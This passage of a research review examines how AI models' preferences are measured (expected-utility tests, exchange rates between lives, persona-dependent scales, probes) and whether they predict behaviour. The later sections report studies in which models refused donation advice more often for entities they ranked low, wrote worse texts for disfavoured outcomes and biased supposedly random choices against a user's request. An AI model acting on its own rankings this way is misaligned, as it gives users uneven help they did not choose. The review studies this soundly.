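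But a chooser can make these choices and still satisfy independence. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who explained them by giving up completeness instead. On Levi's account, some of the options may be incomparable. A chooser who cannot rank two gambles still has to pick one, and might fall back on a secondary rule such as avoiding any risk of ending up with nothing.

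A third explanation keeps all the axioms but describes the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If these count as different outcomes, their utilities can differ and the contradiction disappears.

Chance can also produce the Allais pattern in a language model's choices. If the noise is the same in both pairs, a model that maximizes expected utility should pick A equally often in each, because the difference in expected utility between A and B is the same. If it picks A 60% of the time, it will produce the Allais pattern, A then B, in 24% of repetitions (0.6 × 0.4) and the reverse pattern in another 24%. Researchers should therefore compare how often the two patterns occur instead of counting only the first. Changing the amounts and probabilities would also help, because the original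 problem appears in many textbooks and a model may repeat an answer from its training data.

The researcher could add a small-improvement test to separate incomparability from a failure of independence. If the model's choice probability stays near one half after $1,000 is added to either gamble, the pair provides little evidence against independence.

### Measuring the degree of expected utility maximization

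Helzner argues that a verdict of "rational" or "irrational" discards too much information, and instead estimates a chooser's sensitivity to expected utility, α. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal α times the difference in their expected utilities. At α = 0, choices are random. As α grows, the chooser more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility.

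Only the product of α and the utility difference affects the choices, so doubling all the utilities and halving α would leave the choices the same. Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Values of α can then be compared within one experiment, but not between experiments with different consequences.

The experiment gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tasks. In one, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between draws from urns with prizes of up to $3, where some urns had unknown contents. Each model made 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, for 6,000 choices in total.

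GPT-4o's estimated α on the urn task fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. These values imply that when one urn's expected utility is 0.02 higher than another's, the model picks the better urn 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% of the time at temperature 1.5. GPT-4o's α also fell as temperature rose on the insurance task. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude on either task, but the insurance experiment could only have detected a trend at least about one and a half times as steep as GPT-4o's.

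Some of the apparent randomness must come from sources other than temperature, such as option order or a poorly fitting utility scale. If temperature only rescaled the log-odds of the final answer, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 would have divided α by five, but on the urn task α only halved, from 107 to 52.

A high α is weaker evidence of expected utility maximization than its name suggests. The model estimated the chooser's beliefs about each claim or urn from 32 numbers summarizing its written description. Each task had only 30 items, so the fit could give every item its own beliefs, and therefore almost any expected utility. Helzner acknowledges that the 32 numbers impose no restriction across items and that only the prior limits the beliefs. In effect, the method fits a separate score for each item, much like a Bradley–Terry model, so a program that ranked the urns alphabetically could get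 a high α. Helzner also notes that a dislike of unknown probabilities could appear in the fit as pessimistic beliefs, leaving α unchanged.

Entering the known probabilities directly would make the test more demanding. Helzner describes an extended model that includes choices with known probabilities, but in simulations, 25 of these choices barely improved the utility estimates.

### An exact test without a noise model

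Andrews proposes checking whether any beliefs and any utility function could explain a finite set of choices. For decisions under uncertainty, the proposal uses a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The model receives a budget and buys claims that each pay $1 if a specified event happens. The researcher varies the prices and records how many of each claim the model buys.

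In one example, a model can buy claims that pay out if it rains and claims that pay the same amount if it is sunny. When a rain claim costs $2 and a sun claim costs $1, the model buys more rain claims. If each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, this makes sense only if the model assigns rain at least twice the probability of sun. When both claims cost $1, the model buys more sun claims, which makes sense only if it assigns sun at least as high a probability as rain. No single set of probabilities fits both purchases, so the model fails the test.

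Passing means that some combination of beliefs and a utility function with non-increasing gains explains every purchase in the data. The researcher doesn't need to assume a noise distribution or fit a scale first. Andrews reports no new experiment and found no published tests of this kind on language models.

Because the test is exact, a coherent chooser whose answers vary will sometimes fail it. Andrews suggests a graded score that disregards comparisons between nearly equal purchases. This score would still need a baseline from simulated choosers, as cycle counts do. The test also needs many different prices to be informative, because some combination of beliefs and a utility function could easily explain a few purchases.

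### From utilities to exchange rates

An exchange rate is the number of units of one thing that a chooser values as much as one unit of another. It depends only on the order of the utilities, so measuring it requires weaker assumptions about the utility scale than a lottery test does. If saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person have the same utility, they still do after any rescaling that preserves the order. In principle, a researcher could find the rate by looking for quantities of the two things that the model chooses equally often.

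Mazeika and colleagues found it from fitted curves instead. They collected choices between outcomes of the form "N units of X", estimated a utility for each outcome, and fitted a curve for each X:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The slope a measures how much the quantity matters, and b is the utility of one unit. Let the curves for American and Japanese lives have the same slope but different values of b. The model values N(US) American lives as much as N(JP) Japanese lives when

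a ln N(US) + b(US) = a ln N(JP) + b(JP).

Rearranging gives the exchange rate:

N(US) / N(JP) = exp((b(JP) − b(US)) / a).

The gap between the countries is divided by the slope, and the result goes into an exponential. A model that pays little attention to numbers will therefore produce extreme exchange rates even if its preference between the countries is slight:

| Slope a | Rate for a gap of 0.23 | Gap that gives a rate of 10 |
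|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 0.12 |

If the quantity had no effect at all, any gap would make the rate infinite.

The best-known result of this method is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The formula can give the same ratio for a model that responds strongly to both the number of lives and the country, and for one that barely responds to the number and slightly favors Japan.

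The second chooser has a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23, and a standard deviation of 1 for each outcome's utility. When choosing between saving one Japanese person and one American, it picks the Japanese person 56% of the time. With ten Americans against one Japanese person, it picks each side half the time. With 100 Americans, it still picks the one Japanese person 44% of the time. The phrase "ten to one" hides this chooser's most alarming feature, which is how little the number of people affects its choices.

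Small errors in the gap also change the exchange rate more when the slope is low. If the gap is 0.23 ± 0.1, the rate is between 1.3 and 1.9 at a slope of 0.5, but between about 4 and 27 at a slope of 0.1.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded any curve with a mean squared error above 0.05, and they describe the remaining fits as very close. But this filter does not remove flat curves, so a good fit does not show that the model cares about the quantity. For example, with quantities of 10, 100 and 1,000 and a slope of 0.1, the true utilities are 0.23 apart at each step. A flat line through them has a mean squared error of only 0.035 and would pass.

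If the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate. With slopes of 0.1 for American lives and 0.2 for Japanese lives and the same b, ten Japanese lives are worth 100 American lives, and 100 Japanese lives are worth 10,000. The rate rises from 10 to 100 American lives per Japanese life just because the numbers are larger.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the paper have objected that the prompt leaves open whether one outcome rules out the other, so it does not describe a trade. One critic reran the experiment with options that stated both who was saved and who from the other group died. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the differences between countries and between religions became much smaller but did not disappear.

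The researchers replied that they meant the options to be news relative to an assumed baseline. They also reported that a few other phrasings had given very similar results. The critic answered that news can carry other information. For example, news that someone in the United States survived malaria also implies that someone there caught it, which is unusual and possibly worrying. The researchers pointed out that their question was about terminal illness, which is common everywhere. They added that a version of their prompt with the words "who would otherwise die" already made the trade clear. The critic responded that the published chart seemed to come from a version without those words, and that their reply would not explain why spelling out the trade had changed the results so much.

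The formula allows two explanations for the smaller differences. Spelling out the deaths may have weakened the preference between countries, or it may have made the models more sensitive to the numbers, which lowers the exchange rate even if the gap between countries stays the same. Publishing a and b for both prompts would show which explanation is right.

Another objection is that the first step of the two-step fit, which estimates a separate utility for each quantity, sometimes gets obvious pairs wrong, for example by placing $600,000 above $800,000. The critic suggested building the logarithmic curve, or at least the rule that more is better, into this step. The researchers attributed the reversals to noise and said the reversals often disappeared when they asked about every pair. They also reported nearly identical exchange rates across repeated runs. This is evidence against sampling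 error, but it doesn't rule out a low slope, which would also recur across runs.

The low slope could be partly an artifact. A language model might almost always choose to save ten Americans over one, yet choose less consistently between Americans and Japanese people. A Thurstonian model with independent utilities can't represent both facts, for the same reason that it couldn't represent the horse and the kayak with an extra $50. Its fit is a compromise, which may make the number of lives look less important than it is in direct comparisons.

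Direct questions, such as whether to save one Japanese person or five Americans, would settle much of this. A chooser that firmly trades at ten to one should almost always save the Japanese person, while the number-blind chooser described above would do so only about 52% of the time. Asking this question in both orders, along with one-against-one and one-against-twenty versions, would show how GPT-4o trades lives in this format without the need to fit a curve.

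## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour, and whose they are

Suppose GPT-4o did save one Japanese person over five Americans every time someone asked. That would settle how it answers the question. The claim that the model values Japanese lives more highly needs a longer argument, with four premises:

1. The model's choices fit one scale, across wordings and option orders.
2. The scale ranks outcomes by how much the chooser favors them, and not by some other property.
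3. The chooser is the model itself, and not a character it plays or a public whose opinions it reports.
4. The same ranking affects what the model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes.

Cycle rates, held-out accuracy and the other coherence scores test only the first premise. The rest of the argument concerns construct validity, which more consistent answers can't settle. Anyone who thinks a preference is just a disposition to choose needs only the first premise, but Mazeika and colleagues need the rest too, because they describe the utilities as a value system that could guide an AI's actions.

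### Rankings that need no preferences

Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about what people want, so a model could answer a forced choice by giving the answer most people would give. Abdel Haq and colleagues use GPT-5.4's choices between life stories to help predict the choices of a broadly representative sample of Americans. Both the model and the people had to pick the life they would prefer for themselves. A question about a model's own preferences can therefore measure what it knows about people's preferences.

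If models report common opinion, that would also explain why the utilities of different capable models are similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training text. But most people would not endorse some of the rankings. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the experiments in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, notes that the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries much more than people from Western European countries. Common opinion is a poor explanation for that ranking, although a model might be reporting where it thinks help is most needed.

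A model could also rank outcomes along an obvious dimension from bad to good. In the religion pool of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, DeepSeek V3.2's three highest outcomes each save 1,000 people and its three lowest each save one. Across the religion, animal and country pools, the average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998 within a single religion, species or country. Some of the 98.6% held-out accuracy for religion must therefore come from comparing numbers. Preferring to save more lives is sensible, but a program with no values could also rank these outcomes by number. Predicting the held-out choices from the numbers alone would show how much the fitted scale adds.

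Some studies measure preferences by asking models which things are better. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world". A model can answer that without favoring either one. The five models gave consistent answers. For 36 entities, rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models wrote out in one reply.

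Slama and colleagues also had the models sort the same entities alphabetically, once in pairs and once as a full list. Those two rankings correlated at 0.999 or higher, so the models were more consistent when sorting alphabetically than when ranking by impact. The alphabetical and impact rankings were almost unrelated, which the researchers take to confirm that the impact rankings reflect actual value judgments. This rules out alphabetical order as the explanation, but the control also shows that a model can follow a criterion almost perfectly just because a prompt asks for it.

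### One model with a scale for every role

Mazeika and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whose preferences a scale describes. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians by putting a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question. They also collected a utility for each of 150 US policy proposals, which let them compare the simulated politicians with the language models' default answers.

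The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two politicians on the left, correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. If the utilities follow a joint normal distribution, those for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez order about 6% of pairs differently, and those for Sanders and Trump about 46%. Two unrelated rankings would order half of the pairs differently.

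The same network produced all of these scales. The researchers don't report how well a scale fits each role, so Llama's answers as Trump may be less coherent than its default answers. But the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez scales must both be precise, because independent errors in either would have pulled their correlation well below 0.98.

A good fit therefore shows that the answers follow one ranking, but not whose ranking it is. The Sanders scale describes how Llama portrays Sanders, which may not match the senator's views. Similarly, the scale Llama produces without an assigned role may describe how it portrays a helpful AI assistant.

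The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* include translating prompts and adding typing errors, but neither change assigns the model a role, so they don't test whether its measured preferences depend on one. Utilities that stay stable under all of the paper's checks can still differ greatly when one name in the prompt changes.

One reply is that the default character's preferences matter in practice, however they relate to the rest of the network, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice never assign it a role. Mazeika and colleagues also measured the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in a long software-engineering log and found little drift.

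This reply justifies studying the default character but limits the conclusion to it. Companies assign roles through system prompts, and a long conversation with an opinionated user may shift a model's answers in ways that a software log doesn't. Critics raised this point about models that quickly agree with their users, and the researchers accepted that models may adjust their values in context. A careful report would attribute the ranking to a model's default character under a short, neutral prompt.

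### What internal probes can show

Linear probes predict utilities from a model's internal activations, so they seem to measure the preferences of the model itself rather than those of the character it plays. Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes on activations from single outcomes, so the information needed to predict a choice is present before the model compares outcomes. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents utilities internally.

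A probe trained on a model's choices picks up anything that correlates with them. If the model internally separates good news from bad news, the probe will use that distinction, and it would work just as well on a model that only represents what people like. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the same information when it chooses.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction in its activations to make choices by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and checking whether the choices change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a probe on the default assistant's choices between tasks, then steered along the probe's direction while the model played each of six roles. Steering one task up and the other down moved the probability of choosing the first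 from about 0.05 to about 0.95, averaged over the roles. Steering only one task produced about half that change.

That is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the intervention changed the choices. An earlier report on the same model, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found only a weak effect from steering. The intervention still doesn't show that the assistant's ranking is the model's own, because the direction controlled the choices of every role. With open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make an "evil" role more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

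The direction may therefore represent something like "what the current character would pick". *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also raises the possibility that it tracks compliance with the role prompt. In either case, the direction is part of the process that produces choices, and a model with no preferences beyond its roles would need such a process too.

### Advice and refusals

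Measured preferences matter more if they affect behaviour outside the questionnaire, whoever they belong to. Slama and colleagues tested whether they do, using separate prompts so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They don't name the five models they tested, and they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

In one test, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate it to. For 72 entities, the models' recommendations correlated with the measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

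These correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. A model that judges one charity to have more impact than another would recommend that charity, whether or not the model had any preference of its own. The $100,000 prompt even includes an instruction to give larger amounts to "more useful" entities. The correlations do show that a model's judgments carry over into its advice, which affects where money goes when users follow it.

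Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse. The researchers repeated each donation question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for entities they had ranked lower, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. The stated reasons for refusing also varied with rank. Three models called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, compared with 96% to 99% for the highest-ranked quarter.

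Controversy could still explain this pattern, because a controversial organization may both get a low rank for impact and trigger caution that the developer trained into the model. Including controversial entities that a model ranks highly could separate the two explanations. If caution is the cause, the model should refuse often for those too.

### Accuracy on questions and longer tasks

Slama and colleagues next tested whether the models work better for entities they rank highly. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user explains that a correct answer would win $1,000, which would go to a named entity. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's preference for the entity and its accuracy:

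| Model | 9,427 questions | 3,270 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | −0.10 | 0.07 |

The correlations for B and C are significant in both sets, but the one for D is significant only in the smaller set. The researchers decided before the experiment that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

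Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation was still 0.64 because a rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, and it can be high even when the rise is tiny. Model D did worse for the entities it favored, which should not happen if it worked harder for them. The names in the prompt may affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to motivation.

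On longer tasks, where a model works as an agent with tools, the researchers compared each model's performance for its five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities. They found no significant difference for any model on GAIA, which tests general assistant tasks, or Cybench, which tests cybersecurity. They acknowledge that the experiment could have missed small effects. Each model made 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If 80% of attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of at least about four percentage points on GAIA and eight on Cybench. It would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

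### Writing for a preferred cause

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a preferred outcome works as a reward. The seven models it studies had passed the usual coherence check, with a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944 across outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies.

The researchers then asked the models to write persuasive essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, with each pair shown in both orders and the outcomes hidden.

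The researchers ran further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing at all. The win rates exclude ties:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome against care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
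| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the high-utility outcome. The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of them, so the judges could evidently detect better writing. The models also responded to the promised outcome when it was harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the main result, and the promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake.

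This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The judges called a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 main comparisons. That leaves about 550 decided comparisons per model, too few to reliably detect a win rate below about 56%. The essay prompt also ended by telling the model to focus solely on the topic, which a model could take as an instruction to disregard the sponsor.

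The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion. The researchers chose them because models have probably learned to avoid them, but did not place them on the models' own utility scales. If they had, the outcomes would presumably have ranked near the bottom, and the fitted utilities would have predicted the worse writing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* mentions a similar exception in the main experiment, where the high-utility side won significantly more often at the largest utility gaps, apparently because models wrote worse texts for policies they ranked low. A very low utility may therefore reduce quality even though a high one doesn't improve it.

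A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts had changed the models' writing, and that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, since a model may avoid helping with bioweapons even in a scenario it believes is fake.

The choice of task can also affect whether a preference shows up in the scores. The researchers had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where a strong appeal for effort brought no improvement, and concluded that models already do their best on such tests. If so, a preferred outcome can't raise the scores either, and the small or absent effects on BoolQ and the agent tasks are weaker evidence against preferences than they seem.

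### Free answers, games and random picks

Other studies find that choices carry over to new settings, though they change less about the setting. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The utilities therefore predict more than whether a model picks the letter A or B. But the questions are still hypothetical, and the model has nothing to gain or lose by its answer.

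A training experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the forced-choice answers of a simulated citizen assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its free answers matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and its new highest-utility option 30.0% of the time afterward. The free answers may have changed along with the forced choices, or the same option may have kept the highest utility for most questions. In the second case, the match rate would stay about the same even if the free answers never changed. Comparing the new free answers with the old utilities would show which happened.

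In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report large gaps between the principles a model endorses and the choices it makes in specific situations. They measure the gap as the difference between the probability that a model endorses a principle and the probability that it follows it. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrased questions but follows it in only half of the situations, the gap is 0.4. Over 23 sets of questions, the average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

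A model could show many of these gaps without being inconsistent. In one set, the general question is whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and says which of two women he likes. The first answer is a belief about people in general, while the second is a choice in an assigned role. In another set, a consistent person could say that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but that a car should not hit two people to spare five. Mahajan and colleagues found that the size of such gaps also depends on whether neutral answers are available.

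Games allow a fairer comparison because the same payoffs can appear in both the questions and the play. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers in separate elicitation tasks, then used those preferences to predict play in three social dilemmas, where a player's own payoff conflicts with other goals. Without an assigned role, the models seemed more concerned about others and the environment in the elicitation tasks than in the games. Their play in one game helped predict their play in another, which suggests that they had stable tendencies in the games that the elicitation questions did not capture.

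Measured preferences can also affect behavior against a user's wishes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie by choosing randomly between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation. The bias remained when the models had a tool that gave the time, which they could have used to choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This conflicts with the null result for writing.

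### What a gap between choice and behavior means

A surgeon may like one patient more than another and still operate on both with equal care. Equal care therefore doesn't rule out a preference, but the preference should affect some other behaviour, perhaps which patient the surgeon stops to chat with. The results for language models can be read in a similar way, and the gap between their measured preferences and their behaviour has at least three possible explanations.

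If models had no preferences, the measured rankings should not predict their behaviour when a prompt doesn't call for an evaluation. The biased "random" picks are therefore evidence that models have some preferences, at least for leisure activities. They aren't conclusive, because a model might produce familiar phrases more often in both its ratings and its picks.

If preferences exist but are weak, their effect should grow with the gap in utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* estimates by regression that the win rate rises by 0.4 percentage points per unit of utility, which is indistinguishable from zero. The interval extends up to about two points per unit, or eight points for the largest gaps in the data, so weak preferences remain possible.

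Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences by pushing a model to do good work for everyone. This fits the overall pattern well, since measured rankings show up in advice, refusals and tie-breaks but mostly disappear in graded work. They also suggest that the rankings may be learned associations that are too shallow to drive behavior. Comparing versions of one model with more and less helpfulness training would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts that effects on effort will appear as the training weakens.

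*Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that the absence of desires should be the default assumption, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are probably not a safety concern. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that promising these models an outcome they rank highly does not noticeably improve their writing. If a preference is defined as a comparative evaluation, a model could have preferences that never affect its effort. Such preferences could still harm people, for example if the exchange rates between countries carried over into the model's advice about where to send aid.

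### Designing a convincing validation study

A study that tested the whole argument would need several parts that existing studies have only separately:

- Separate rankings of the same outcomes by what the model prefers, what most people would prefer and what is best for the world. Only pairs on which these rankings disagree can show that the model's own preferences predict its behavior better than the alternatives do.
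- Behaviors that leave the model some discretion, such as breaking ties or dividing a limited search budget, alongside work that judges can grade. The researchers should state the expected direction and size of each effect in advance.
- Harmful outcomes placed on the same utility scale as the others, to show whether that scale also accounts for the drop in quality.
- Repetition with typical company system prompts and with assigned roles. If behavior follows the scale of whichever role is active, the preferences belong to the role.
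- Enough data for small effects. An 80% chance of detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 decided comparisons for each model.
- An intervention on the ranking itself. The researchers could train a model to reverse its forced choices between two groups of outcomes, without training it on any other task, and then measure its advice, tie-breaks and effort again. If these reverse as well, the ranking and the behavior have a common basis in the network. If only the letters change, the scale describes how the model fills in a questionnaire.
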